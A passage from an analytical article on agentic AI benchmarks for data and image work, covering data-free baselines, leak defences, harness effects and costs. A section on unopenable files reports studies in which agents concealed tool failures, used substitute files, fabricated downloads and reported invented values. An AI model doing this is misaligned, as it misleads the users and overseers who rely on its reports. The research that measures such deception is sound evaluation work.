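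The gains were much larger than those in the other ablations. Claude Opus 5 rose from 24.4% to between 64% and 66%, depending on the harness, and Kimi K3 rose from 20.9% to 64.2%. But GLM-4.6V, the weakest model tested with tools, fell from 10.8% to 7.0%. Lau and colleagues interpret the improvement as evidence of a "perception gap", meaning that the models have much of the necessary scientific knowledge but cannot apply it to what they see at first glance. They call the remaining errors an "interpretation gap", in which models misread scientific conventions or lack specialist knowledge.

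The improvement has more than one possible cause, though. Enlarging an image helps a model see it better, while measuring it replaces a visual estimate with a calculation. The runs with tools also used 10 to 432 times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

Individual runs show these causes separately. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) repeats the benchmark with code and image viewing for every model. In one task, the agent has to find protein spot 22 on a gel, an image in which proteins are spread out by size, and read its molecular weight from a scale at the side. The correct range is 40 to 50 kilodaltons. Three agents went about it differently:

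- GPT-6 Astra opened the image, enlarged it four times, looked again and gave the correct range. It took six turns and measured nothing.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the marks on the scale, sharpened the contrast, drew reference lines and calculated a weight of about 48.7 for the centre of the spot. It also gave the correct range, after 18 turns.
- Grok 4.7 looked at 20 images over 27 turns, with grids and reference lines, and answered 50 to 70. It had apparently located the printed label "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot. Claude's calculation puts the label at about 53, which explains the error.

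Grok's failure shows a limit of measurement. A script can measure a mark's position precisely, but something has to determine which mark to measure, and here that required recognising a faint spot. Across the benchmark, more inspection doesn't reliably improve scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they scored 60% and 59% respectively.

MKA and VIALS together cover three of the four combinations of viewing images and using code, but on different tasks. On MKA, code without viewing reached 89% of Gemini 4 Carbon's score with both. On VIALS, viewing without code reached about 37% of Claude Opus 5's best score with both. These results don't show that code matters more than viewing, because the VIALS questions often depend on counting and fine measurement, which suit code, and much of the MKA score may not depend on images at all. Running all four combinations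 on the same tasks would give a fairer comparison.

### Does a workaround count?

An agent that uses code to read a scanned table does not seem to have avoided the skill under test, because the content is text and numbers, and reading them by eye is no better than reading them with software. For a photograph of a road, however, the content is something like "this dark patch is a hole", and no step in the agent's scripts amounted to recognising that.

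An agent without a viewing tool may still be able to interpret images. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, took a picture of a playing card, 100 pixels wide and 150 high, and wrote its colour values into a text file as a list of 45,000 numbers. They left out the dimensions, so the file didn't show where each row ended. GPT-6 Astra was allowed to read the file but not to use any other tool. Its best guess, the jack of spades, was correct, and it guessed correctly again when the picture was 94 pixels wide. The picture came from Wikipedia and the model may have seen it in training, so this one example is weak evidence about images in general. But it does show that this is possible, as do Gemini 4 Carbon's character pictures. Visual necessity measures how much an agent depends on one channel, so a model that can interpret pixel values written as text will score lower without being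 any worse at seeing.

Models without native vision, which Artificial Analysis discusses separately in VIALS-AA, also raise the question of whether an agent needs to see the images. *SeeingEye Agentic Information Flow Unlocks Multimodal Reasoning in Text Only LLMs*, for example, pairs a text-only model with a small vision-language model that describes images to it. The text-only model can query it for clarification when a description is not enough. The pair outperformed much larger vision-language models on most of the reported benchmarks, even though the text-only model never receives an image.

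One good reason to build tests that force a model to use sight is that a wrong answer is easier to interpret when there is only one way to reach the right one. Another is that code transfers badly. Scripts that nearly worked on a clean drawing were useless on a photograph, and their failure led to a confident report of no damage. Lau and colleagues add that speed matters, because laboratories now produce very large numbers of images, and a model that needs hundreds of times as many tokens for each one removes less of the bottleneck. They think a competent model should be able to answer from the image alone, as scientists do.

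That last comparison is less convincing than it sounds. The experts who checked the VIALS questions took 16 minutes on average, including the time to write out their reasons. In at least one question, about the amount of a protein in different lanes of a blot, the correct ranking depends on a 5% difference between two lanes. Lau and colleagues establish that difference by densitometry, which measures the darkness of the bands. Four of the ten models called the two lanes equal. It's hard to see why measuring the bands would be cheating for a model when it wouldn't be for a scientist.

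The main argument for accepting any method is that analysts use whatever tools give a reliable answer, so a test that bans those tools measures a restricted version of the work. On VIALS, the restriction lowers Claude Opus 5's score by about 40 points. A ban on workarounds would also be hard to define, because a model can read an image as a list of numbers.

Whether a benchmark should require the agent to view the images depends on what the score is for. If a firm wants to know whether an agent can handle its scanned invoices, it doesn't matter how the agent reads them. But a score that an agent could get through text recognition is little evidence that a model can interpret photographs. Viewing images and processing them with tools such as text recognition are best treated as different skills, which overlap on clean, regular images but not on photographs or medical scans. A benchmark that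 allows either method can still show this by reporting scores with and without viewing for each kind of image, which would be more informative than one overall average.

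## Does the agent need to open the data files?

An agent without an image viewer still has the image files and can process them with code. A harsher experiment withholds the files altogether and leaves the agent with only the question. The score it then reaches is the data-free baseline. The relative drop shows how far this falls below the normal score:

R = (S(with files) − S(without files)) / S(with files)

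If an agent scores 60% with the files and 36% without them, it loses 40% of its accuracy, so R is 40%. R would be close to 100% on a test where every task depends on its data and the answers are too specific to guess.

In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on three benchmarks whose files are tables. QRData contains statistical and causal questions, many of them from textbooks. In DiscoveryBench, the agent has to find a relationship in scientific data and state it as a hypothesis. DAEval is the public question set of InfiAgent-DABench.

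| Benchmark | Relative drop without files | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| QRData | 40.5% | 59.5% |
| DiscoveryBench | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| DAEval | 86.8% | 13.2% |

(The drops are almost certainly relative and not in percentage points. According to *Agentics 2.0* (2026), the best DiscoveryBench score in an earlier comparison was 33.7 out of 100, which leaves no room to fall by 44.4 points.)

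On QRData and DiscoveryBench, agents kept more than half of their accuracy without seeing any data. Agents may well open the files when they have them, but a correct answer to a task they can solve without data is poor evidence that they analysed anything.

### Where the answers come from

Agents can sometimes answer from memory without opening a data file. One QRData question is about which group in a migraine trial had more patients free of pain 24 hours after acupuncture. The agent searched its folders, found no data file, and recognised the trial as a textbook example. It typed the results into its code from memory (10 of 43 patients in the treatment group and 2 of 46 in the control group). It then calculated both percentages and gave the right answer. DiscoveryBench could have the same problem, because its reference solutions follow the methods of published papers, most of them highly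 cited (*AstaBench*, 2025).

A model can sometimes answer from prior knowledge even if it has never seen the dataset. Another QRData question asks whether the variable "smoke" is numerical or categorical, and the agent answered "categorical" from the name alone. A statistician would expect the same, but the column might instead contain cigarettes per day, and the statistician could check with one line of code.

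The wording of a question can also give the answer away. *GenoMAS* (2025) tests a baseline that does no analysis on 20 DiscoveryBench tasks. On nine of them, the baseline scored about 70 out of 100 by repeating the query as its hypothesis, under a grader that gave the reference hypothesis itself only 85. On the other eleven, it scored about 1.5. The notable result is that nine of the 20 tasks needed no analysis. The gap in scores is expected, because the tasks were grouped by whether the baseline could solve them.

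Finally, the agent can guess. The question about smoking has two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time. One of the bioinformatics questions that Nie and colleagues added asks for a fraction and offers 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If *g* is the score from random guessing, a fairer measure of how much of its score the agent keeps without the files is (S(without files) − *g*) / (S(with files) − *g*). If every question had four options, *g* would be 25%, and the agent that fell from 60% to 36% would keep 31%, about half the uncorrected figure.

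DAEval makes it harder to answer without opening the data files. In one task, the agent has to delete every passenger without a cabin number, then report the number of rows left and the median age used to fill gaps in the age column. The table appears to be the Titanic passenger list, which will be in any model's training data, but few texts would state those two results together.

A data-free score alone can't distinguish these causes. Testers can detect memorised answers by changing the data so that the correct answer changes, as Li and colleagues did for DataSpace by sampling rows. To find out how much the options reveal about the answer, testers can withhold the question instead of the data. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish test of vision-language models, includes a condition in which the model sees the image and the options but no question.

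### Filtering out tasks that need no data

Nie and colleagues gave five leading models the tasks without the files and removed any task that at least three of them still answered correctly. On QRData, this lowered the score of every model they compared, by up to about 21% in relative terms, and smaller open models lost the most. They interpret the fall as evidence that shortcuts had inflated the earlier scores. The removal of easy questions could also explain it. A question like the one about smoking is very easy with the file too, so removing it would lower the score even of an agent that always reads its data.

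The filter also removes some sound questions by luck. Suppose a question really does need its data and has four options, and each of the five models guesses independently. The probability that at least three are right is

10 × (1/4)³ × (3/4)² + 5 × (1/4)⁴ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁵ = 106/1024 ≈ 10%

The filter removes 21% of sound questions with three options and 50% of those with two, but almost none that ask for a precise number. These figures assume that the models guess independently, which is optimistic because models trained on similar text tend to favour the same option. If all five always made the same guess, the filter would remove 25% of sound four-option questions.

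The filter also keeps tasks that two of the five models can answer from memory. Those five models could therefore still average up to 40% accuracy on the remaining tasks without the data files, and a newer model may be able to answer more of them from memory.

A faulty question easily passes the filter, because models are unlikely to match a wrong reference answer. Nie and colleagues reviewed every item by hand before filtering. *MemLens* (2026), a test of memory for long conversations with images, uses two model judges instead. One rejects questions that can be answered from the text alone, and the other checks that the image and question together are enough to reach the answer.

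### Withholding images

The evidence above comes from tables. Researchers have run the equivalent experiment with images mostly on single-turn tests. *MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) withheld the images or video from six well-known benchmarks and left the questions unchanged. Four leading models of late 2025 kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average, with a range of 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks.

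Guessing inflates these figures. One of the six benchmarks has only yes/no questions. On another, a medical test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 65.5% with images and 43.9% without them, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. After correction for guessing, it kept 52%, still a lot for a test of medical images. The accuracy gained from the image also varies by subject, ranging from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points across ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026).

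The result also depends on whether the prompt says the image is missing. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the prompt said so and asked for a best guess than when it received the question as if the image were attached. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model responding as if an image is present uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. If so, a filter that uses prompts disclosing the missing image will overlook some questions that can be answered without it. The same could apply to agents, which can find that a folder is empty without being told.

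Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean, which removes a question if any of the models under comparison answers it correctly without the image. With three models, it removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. But if the three models had guessed at random, the filter would still have removed 49% of five-option questions and 58% of four-option ones. The remaining questions are also those that every model got wrong without the image, which helps explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the ones left in a five-option microscopy test, below the 20% expected from chance.

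The rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks after filtering, which Asadi and colleagues cite as a sign that the original rankings were unreliable. Both changes were small, with the second and third models swapping places and scoring within 2 points of each other on the 428 and 514 remaining questions. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all three benchmarks before and after filtering.

*CaptionQA* (2025) asks a text-only model each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and removes the question if accuracy is more than slightly above chance. This separates knowledge from lucky guesses better than a single attempt does, but a threshold so close to chance still discards many sound questions. That loss matters less for questions that a model generates in bulk than for tasks that take an expert several hours to write.

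*VisualFLIP* (2026) compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options when given the real image and when given noise. It drops the question if the two distributions are nearly the same (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.1 or less). Lucky guesses don't affect the result because the method doesn't mark answers, but it needs access to the model's probabilities and works only for multiple-choice questions.

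*See2Think* (2026) replaces the image with a written description and removes questions that a model then solves in at least three of five attempts. This tests whether text can convey the information needed to answer, so it may remove a question that does depend on information in the image.

### When a file cannot be opened

In a data-free test, researchers remove the files on purpose. In ordinary use, a file may be damaged, missing or in a format the agent can't read, and the agent should report this. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents do so in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* They gave 11 models 200 tasks in the Smolagents harness. The tasks were of five types, and each had a built-in obstacle. The prompts didn't encourage deception. A model judge checked whether the agent's final report admitted the problem or disclosed that the agent had used another source.

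| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading the file fail | Answers without mentioning the failure or another source | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answers without mentioning the gap or another source | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is readable | Uses the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
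| The agent has to download a file but has no download tool | Writes a fake file without saying so | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | Writes a fake file without saying so | 45.0% | 0–70% |

The transcripts show that agents often had clear evidence of the failure. In one run, the agent's code printed "Dose found: None" for a drug, and the agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. In the download tasks, some agents wrote a document under the requested file name, then analysed it as if it were genuine.

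Guo and colleagues define deception as occurring when Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*), where *g* is the goal, *R* is the final report, τ is the full record of the run, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This means the report looks like a success although the run was a failure. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. A grader that sees only the final answer can't make this comparison because it has no access to τ, and it may even reward deception. On a four-option question, an agent that reports it couldn't open the file gets no points, while one that picks an option at random gets a quarter of a point on average.

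Nie and colleagues describe two failures in which the final answer alone doesn't show how the agent reached it. GPT-5.1 had to find the gene with the highest score among 2,000 candidates, but its calculation timed out, so it submitted the first gene on the list. Qwen3-Coder had to compare blood and lung cells in a dataset with no cells labelled as blood. It used lymph node cells instead and got 0.1761, while the reference answer was 0.0668. The experts had also used a substitute, spleen cells, so the mistake was in the choice of tissue.

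Strict answer formats seem to make the problem worse. Guo and colleagues retested three models on the first two task types without a required format, such as a choice between fixed options, and the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Instructing the models to report problems and not to guess also helped, but the rates on the affected tasks were still 25–50%. Benchmarks that grade by exact match depend on strict formats, so they may encourage models to leave failures unreported, which exact-match grading can't detect.

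OpenAI found a similar effect with images. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model o3 gave deceptive responses to 87% of chart questions whose images had been removed. The rate was 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version, which had been trained with rewards for admitting it couldn't do a task. The rate rose again with GPT-5.2. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts it at 88.8% when the question demanded a strict format, such as a single integer, and 54% when it didn't. When the browsing tool was broken, however, GPT-5.2's rate was 9.1%, so a model can evidently be honest about one kind of missing input but not another. Because rates change this much between versions, results for models from 2025 are a poor guide to current ones, and each model needs its own test.

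### Protecting a test from leaks

A test has leaked when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, or when the agent can find them online during a run. Benchmark builders have several defences against leaks, but most make the test harder for outsiders to check.

Keeping the tasks private prevents models from learning them directly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Because QRData and DAEval are public, Nie and colleagues could find a QRData question with two identical options and a DAEval reference answer without the p-value the question asked for. Private questions can also still contain clues that let a model answer without the data. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every leading vision-language model, and it beat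 radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions evidently followed the same patterns as the public ones.

A builder can also publish the questions and withhold only the answers. For DSGym's prediction tasks, Nie and colleagues chose contests that still accept submissions on Kaggle, a data-science competition website. Kaggle scores the agent's predictions. Outsiders can inspect each task and submit their own predictions, but they can't examine the answers, and they depend on Kaggle to keep the contest open. Earlier competitors' published solutions may also be in the model's training data.

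Recent data become less useful as they age. Nie and colleagues preferred recent contests, but their hard set goes back to 2017 and their easy set includes the Titanic passenger list. Asadi and colleagues recommend tests that change regularly, but each new version needs its own review, and scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Recomputing the answer after changing the data, as in DataSpace, is easier to audit, because anyone with the new data and the query can repeat the calculation.

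Cutting off the internet limits outside checking the least, since others can repeat the run under the same conditions. Nie and colleagues disabled web search in all their evaluations. This prevents an agent from looking up answers but doesn't affect what the model memorized in training, as the acupuncture example shows. When a test requires browsing, OpenAI blocks certain websites and uses a classifier to inspect the browsing records for cheating. Outsiders would need both the list of blocked sites and the records to check how well that worked.

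Publishing a data-free baseline for each new model would make any of these defences easier to judge, even for a private test, because the score doesn't reveal the questions. For a multimodal workspace, the most informative version would withhold one kind of file at a time. This would show, for example, whether an agent can score well without the photographs even if it scores poorly without the tables.

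## Tools, agent software and budgets

A model's score can change a lot with the software that runs it as an agent (the harness), even when the tasks, files and grading stay the same. On DataSpace, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 solved 127 of the 410 tasks in one harness and 190 in another. The score also depends on the model, the tools and the budget, which limits turns, time and money. If two results differ in only one of these four factors, that factor explains the gap, apart from chance. If they differ in several, readers can't tell how much each contributed.

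### A small set of tools

Singh and colleagues ran MKA in Stirrup, an open-source harness that Artificial Analysis maintains. Its four tools are code execution, image viewing, web search and finish. The code execution tool runs shell commands and Python scripts, and stops any command after 300 seconds. The finish tool checks that every file the agent says it has produced exists before it ends the session.

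These tools are enough for a wide range of office work because code can do most of it. For example, the agent has no tool for opening a PDF, so to look at page 12 of a report, it runs a program that turns the page into an image, then views the image. To make a slide deck, it writes a script that builds the file.

The loop runs for up to 250 turns or eight hours. If the model replies without calling a tool, the harness prompts it to continue. When the conversation fills 70% of the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), the harness shortens the earlier part. In the last 20 turns, the harness adds a warning with the number of turns left so the agent can submit what it has.

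The tests also differ in how they score runs that reach the limit. On MKA, the grader marks whatever files the agent produced before time ran out, so a half-finished workbook can still earn points. On DataSpace, a run that uses up its budget counts as wrong.

### Settings that can change the result

Singh and colleagues used the same settings for every model. The only setting they varied was image viewing, in the ablation that lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 5.94 points. Nobody has measured how the other settings affect MKA scores, but each could plausibly affect them.

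Agent software differs in how much information it gives the agent about its files at the start. Stirrup provides only their names and locations, while BabelBench's harness lists a table's columns in the opening message. A preview saves a turn and helps the agent decide which files to open, but it might not help a strong model much. When Li and colleagues examined 136 DataSpace tasks that Grok 4.5 had failed, only three of the failures came from choosing the wrong source.

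Image resolution matters for drawings and scans with small print. Stirrup's viewing tool is designed to keep an image's original resolution, but a harness could shrink large images to save tokens (the short pieces of text or image that a model processes). If it reduced a drawing from 6,000 pixels across to 1,500, a digit 20 pixels high would shrink to 5 pixels and probably be unreadable. The agent could avoid this by using code to crop the original drawing and then viewing the crop, but only if it detected that something was too small to read.

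The sandbox for MKA comes with LibreOffice, the text-recognition program Tesseract and Python packages for PDF and Office files. If these were missing, an agent with internet access could install them in a few turns, but one without it would have to write its own text recognition or look at every page. The installed software can therefore affect a benchmark's visual necessity, since an agent with poor software for reading scans depends more on viewing them.

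Removing web search from Stirrup would not cut the agent off from the internet, because the code it runs can also connect. On DataSpace, the agent's code has no network access. Internet access lets an agent look up industry standards, as a professional would, but it may also let the agent find information online that it was supposed to read from a drawing.

The time limit on each command matters as well as the overall limit. An agent on MKA could have seven hours left and still have a six-minute calculation cut off. A good agent would split the calculation into parts, while a worse one might submit a guess, as GPT-5.1 did in the gene task.

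Many models have a reasoning-effort setting that controls how long they reason before each reply. Li and colleagues left it at each provider's default, so their results reflect those defaults as well as the models.

### Six models in one harness, one model in five

Li and colleagues ran two controlled comparisons on DataSpace. In the first, they ran six backbones in DataSpace-Agent, a simple harness they wrote with tools for running shell commands, viewing an image and submitting a table. The limits were 60 model turns, 50 tool actions and 30 minutes per task. In the second, they ran MiMo-V2.5 in five harnesses: DataSpace-Agent, Smolagents, and the coding agents Codex (OpenAI), Claude Code (Anthropic) and Grok Build (xAI).

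| Backbone | Harness | Tasks solved (of 410) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | DataSpace-Agent | 272 | 66.34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DataSpace-Agent | 265 | 64.63 |
| Kimi K3 | DataSpace-Agent | 219 | 53.41 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | DataSpace-Agent | 161 | 39.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | DataSpace-Agent | 135 | 32.93 |
| MiniMax M3 | DataSpace-Agent | 117 | 28.54 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Grok Build | 190 | 46.34 |
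| MiMo-V2.5 | Claude Code | 183 | 44.63 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Codex | 143 | 34.88 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | Smolagents | 127 | 30.98 |

Scores range over 37.80 points across backbones and 15.36 across harnesses. Both ranges depend on which backbones and harnesses the team chose to include, so they don't show that the backbone matters two and a half times as much. Including one very weak model or one very bad harness would have widened the corresponding range.

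The harness effect is still large enough to change how MiMo-V2.5 compares with other models. In Grok Build, it makes up half of the gap to Kimi K3 in DataSpace-Agent. In Smolagents, it falls slightly below Claude Sonnet 5 in DataSpace-Agent. (The gaps between the top two backbones and between the top two harnesses are both only seven tasks, which is too few to say which is better.)

The second comparison doesn't isolate the harness perfectly, because all five harnesses had the same 30-minute deadline but each had its own limit on actions. The different limits probably had little effect, since MiMo-V2.5 averaged 19 actions in DataSpace-Agent, far below the limit of 50.

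A harness's results on one benchmark do not carry over well to others. The best system on AgenticDataBench was Kimi-K2.5 in Codex, but on DataSpace, Codex did worse than a harness with three tools. The size of the harness's effect also varies. On VIALS, changing the harness changed Claude Opus 5's score by only about two points, while the software in *GRACE* nearly doubled a small model's score.

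A bigger gap in the evidence is that Li and colleagues tested only 10 of the 30 possible pairs of backbone and harness. For two backbones and two harnesses, the missing quantity is the interaction:

I = [S(*m*₁, *h*₁) − S(*m*₂, *h*₁)] − [S(*m*₁, *h*₂) − S(*m*₂, *h*₂)]

If I is zero, one backbone leads the other by the same amount in both harnesses, so a test in either one is enough to compare them. If I is large, the ranking may depend on the harness. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 came fifth in DataSpace-Agent but might have done much better in Claude Code, where nobody ran it. Running the 20 missing combinations would have cost about $1,400 at the prices Li and colleagues report, assuming similar token use.

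The analysis of Grok 4.5's failures suggests what a better harness could fix. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a cause for each of the 136 failures from the record of the run, and a researcher checked each cause. In 60 of them, Grok had computed the right result but submitted a table with extra or missing columns. A harness might prevent many of these errors by making the agent list the requested columns at the start and compare its table with the list before submitting. Allowing more actions would have helped much less, because only four failures came from running out of actions without an earlier mistake.

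### What the best competition entries had in common

DataSpace was also the test used in the KDD Cup 2026, a competition where teams built complete agents and competed under the same resource limits. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), written by the competition's organisers, compares the code of the ten highest-ranked entries.

All ten turn the contents of documents and videos into structured data, such as tables, before computing an answer. Nine limit how many times the agent may try to repair a failed step, and seven check the extracted data, for example by counting rows. Six keep the extracted data for later attempts at the same task. Only three have a separate specification of what the output must contain, although wrong columns were the most common cause of Grok 4.5's failures in the other study.

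Several entries also manage their time. The fifth-place agent measures how long its first pass takes and starts another only if that would leave at least 420 seconds to choose the final answer. The runner-up normally aims for four attempts that agree. It stops after ten attempts, or after five if none has produced a valid answer.

These counts don't show that the features made these teams successful. The organisers published no matching counts for lower-ranked entries, which may have had the same features, and they didn't test whether removing any feature lowered the score.

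Agreement between attempts looks like strong confirmation, but it can be weak when the attempts share their evidence. The runner-up extracts tables from the documents once and reuses them in every attempt. Suppose that an extracted table contains a harmful error 10% of the time, that each attempt then calculates correctly 80% of the time, and that two wrong calculations never give the same result. A single attempt is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If four attempts agree, the probability that they are right is

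(0.9 × 0.8⁴) / (0.9 × 0.8⁴ + 0.1 × 0.8⁴) = 90%

The factor 0.8⁴ cancels, so the result would be 90% for any number of agreeing attempts. Agreement rules out errors in the calculation but can't reveal errors in the table, because every attempt uses the same one. If each attempt extracted its own table, four matching answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time, even if every faulty extraction contained the same error. That figure assumes independent extractions, which is optimistic because a model that misreads a page once may well misread it again.

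The winning entry shows that repeated attempts can also miss the same thing. It chooses the tables relevant to a question by repeated voting. It left out a needed table five times on the 33 tasks where the organisers could check its choice. In two of those cases, the missing table received no votes in any of five rounds. The team had allowed for this by letting the agent open unselected tables later.

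Li and colleagues suggest a better experiment that would keep the model, tasks and total budget fixed, vary how attempts share evidence, and insert known errors into the extracted tables to see whether the agent finds them.

### Clicking instead of coding

The harnesses described so far let the agent work on files directly with code. Others give it a desktop, which it sees through screenshots and controls with a mouse and keyboard. Some of these also provide the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons, menus and other elements on the screen, with their positions.

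In 2024, the best agent on *Spider2-V*, GPT-4V, completed 14.0% of 494 tasks in professional data software, with a limit of 15 turns and one hour per task. That score is now out of date, but an experiment with GPT-4o on some of the tasks still shows how much better information can improve an agent's score. GPT-4o completed 4.2% of them with screenshots alone and 12.6% with the accessibility tree alone. It completed 16.3%, almost four times the screenshot-only rate, when it had both and three further aids: numbered boxes that linked the tree to the screenshot, error messages for failed actions, and extracts from software manuals.

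*DashboardQA* (Kartha, Masry and colleagues, 2025) has 405 questions about 112 interactive dashboards. To answer them, an agent has to set filters, switch tabs and combine numbers from several views within 25 steps. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) consists of 275 data-science tasks on an Ubuntu desktop with a code editor, a notebook program and a browser. An agent may write Python, but it has to open a program and type the code into it, and it has only 15 steps.

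| Test | Model | Screenshots only (%) | Screenshots and accessibility tree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DashboardQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.86 | 38.69 |
| DashboardQA | GPT-4o | 11.50 | 22.94 |
| DashboardQA | OpenAI Computer-Using Agent | 22.69 | 18.50 |
| DSAgentBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.55 | 56.70 |
| DSAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23.63 | 29.81 |
| DSAgentBench | GPT-4o | 19.34 | 24.54 |
| DSAgentBench | OpenAI Computer-Using Agent | 8.13 | 6.61 |

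On DashboardQA, giving agents the accessibility tree reverses a ranking. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10.83 points with screenshots alone but trails it by 20.19 points with the tree. This 31-point swing comes from changing only what the harness shows the model. Neither team explains why the tree lowers the OpenAI agent's score on both tests. The agent may be better adapted to screenshots, and the tree's long text may interfere with its performance.

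Kartha and colleagues also paired GPT-4o with Jedi-7B, a small model that finds positions on a screen. This raised GPT-4o's screenshot-only score from 11.50% to 33.09%, which suggests that GPT-4o alone often chose the right item to click but got its position wrong. In some runs the harness caused mistakes by taking the screenshot before the dashboard had finished updating, so the agent kept an outdated number.

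In the DSAgentBench results published in August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 56.70%. Three people who did the tasks in the same environment reached 85.09%, while the open-source agents all scored below 1%. Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5 and 5.5, so the best current models would probably do better.

Part of the remaining gap comes from operating the desktop. Rahman and colleagues sorted each model's failures by cause. For GPT-4o, 80% were grounding failures, in which the model did not connect its plan to the right place on the screen. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33% came from grounding, 9% from the terminal, and 58% from faulty code or reasoning. If direct access to code had prevented every grounding and terminal failure, Claude's score would have risen from 57% to about 75%. The true gain would probably be smaller, because some of those runs would have failed later for another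 reason.

A cleaner test would run the same tasks in a harness like Stirrup, but nobody seems to have done this. When Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to prefer the terminal where possible, its score rose only from 19.34% to 20.73%. The agent still had to find and operate the terminal through screenshots, so the result is weak evidence about direct access to code.

They also raised GPT-4o's limit from 15 steps to 50, and its score rose from 24.54% to 25.81%, a gain of three or four tasks. GPT-4o had used all 15 steps in about 94% of the runs they examined for timing, so it seems to have been stuck rather than short of steps. A higher limit might, however, have turned some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures into successes, since half of its successful runs took 12 steps or more, close to the limit.

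Graphical interfaces may sometimes be easier for agents than a command line. On Spider2-V, GPT-4o completed 20.1% of the tasks that needed only clicking and 7.1% of those that needed only a command line. Spider2-V argues that buttons spare the user from writing complicated code. The comparison is weak because there were only 28 command-line tasks, of which GPT-4o completed two, and the agent had to reach the command line through the desktop.

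A test with a graphical interface is right for work that an agent can't do through code, such as reading a published dashboard whose underlying data are unavailable. If the agent will receive the data files, a test with direct access to code is more informative.

### What a run costs

On MKA, all four models had the same turn limit and deadline, but they used very different numbers of turns and amounts of time.

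| Model | Headline score (%) | Turns per task | Tokens per task (millions) | Minutes per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.56 | 128.8 | 40.48 | 83.2 | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.34 | 46.6 | 7.05 | 29.2 | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.01 | 91.4 | 19.96 | 33.8 | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.24 | 29.0 | 2.43 | 18.5 | $6.03 |

The number of tokens grows much faster than the number of turns because the model processes the whole conversation again at every turn. If each turn adds *c* tokens to the conversation, the total input after *n* turns is

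*c* + 2*c* + … + *nc* = *c* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

Claude Fable 5.2 took 4.4 times as many turns as GPT-6 Astra, so the formula predicts about 19 times as many input tokens, close to the actual figure of about 17. The cost rises more slowly than the token count because providers store the repeated part of the conversation and charge less for it. On MKA, between 94% and 98% of the input was stored text.

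Claude Fable 5.2 cost 6.3 times as much per task as Gemini 4 Carbon and scored 2.22 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.94 to +5.49), so the extra spending may not have improved the score. Running all 200 tasks would cost about $7,100 with Fable and $1,100 with Carbon.

Token counts are a poor guide to cost when comparing models from different companies. GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens as Carbon but cost slightly more. On DataSpace, GPT-5.6 Sol used 74% fewer tokens than Grok 4.5 but cost 20 cents per task, compared with 17 cents for Grok. MiMo-V2.5 cost 1.1 cents per task. Per solved task, it cost less than 3 cents, compared with about 25 cents for Grok. MiMo-V2.5 is the weaker model, but it could be better value for someone who can check answers at low cost.

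For five of the six models on DataSpace, all but GPT-5.6 Sol, failed tasks used 1.2 to 3.2 times as many tokens as solved ones. An agent's heavy use of its budget is therefore not evidence of careful work. The difference doesn't show that long runs cause failure, since hard tasks probably lead to both.

### A common harness or each maker's own?

Singh and colleagues chose a small harness maintained by another organisation so that no model would benefit from software written for it. Differences in score and token use then come from the models and their settings. Other researchers can also repeat the test because the harness is open source and its version is known.

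A shared harness may suit some models better than others. A model trained with a different set of tools could waste turns on unfamiliar ones. A minimal harness also favours models that plan and check their work without help. The limits can also vary between models, because Stirrup allows a context window of up to a million tokens only if the model supports it. A model with a smaller window loses detail from its earlier work sooner.

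The argument for testing each model in its maker's own harness is that people often use models this way. A company can adapt its software to its model's strengths and weaknesses, so a test without that software may underestimate what customers get. DataSpace's harness comparison doesn't establish how much this match matters, because it ran MiMo-V2.5 in coding agents made by other companies.

Results are harder to interpret and repeat when each model runs in its maker's own harness. If Claude in Claude Code beat GPT in Codex, the cause could be the model, the software or both. These products also change often, so the same model might score differently in later versions than in the ones Li and colleagues used (Claude Code 2.1.217 and Codex 0.145.0).

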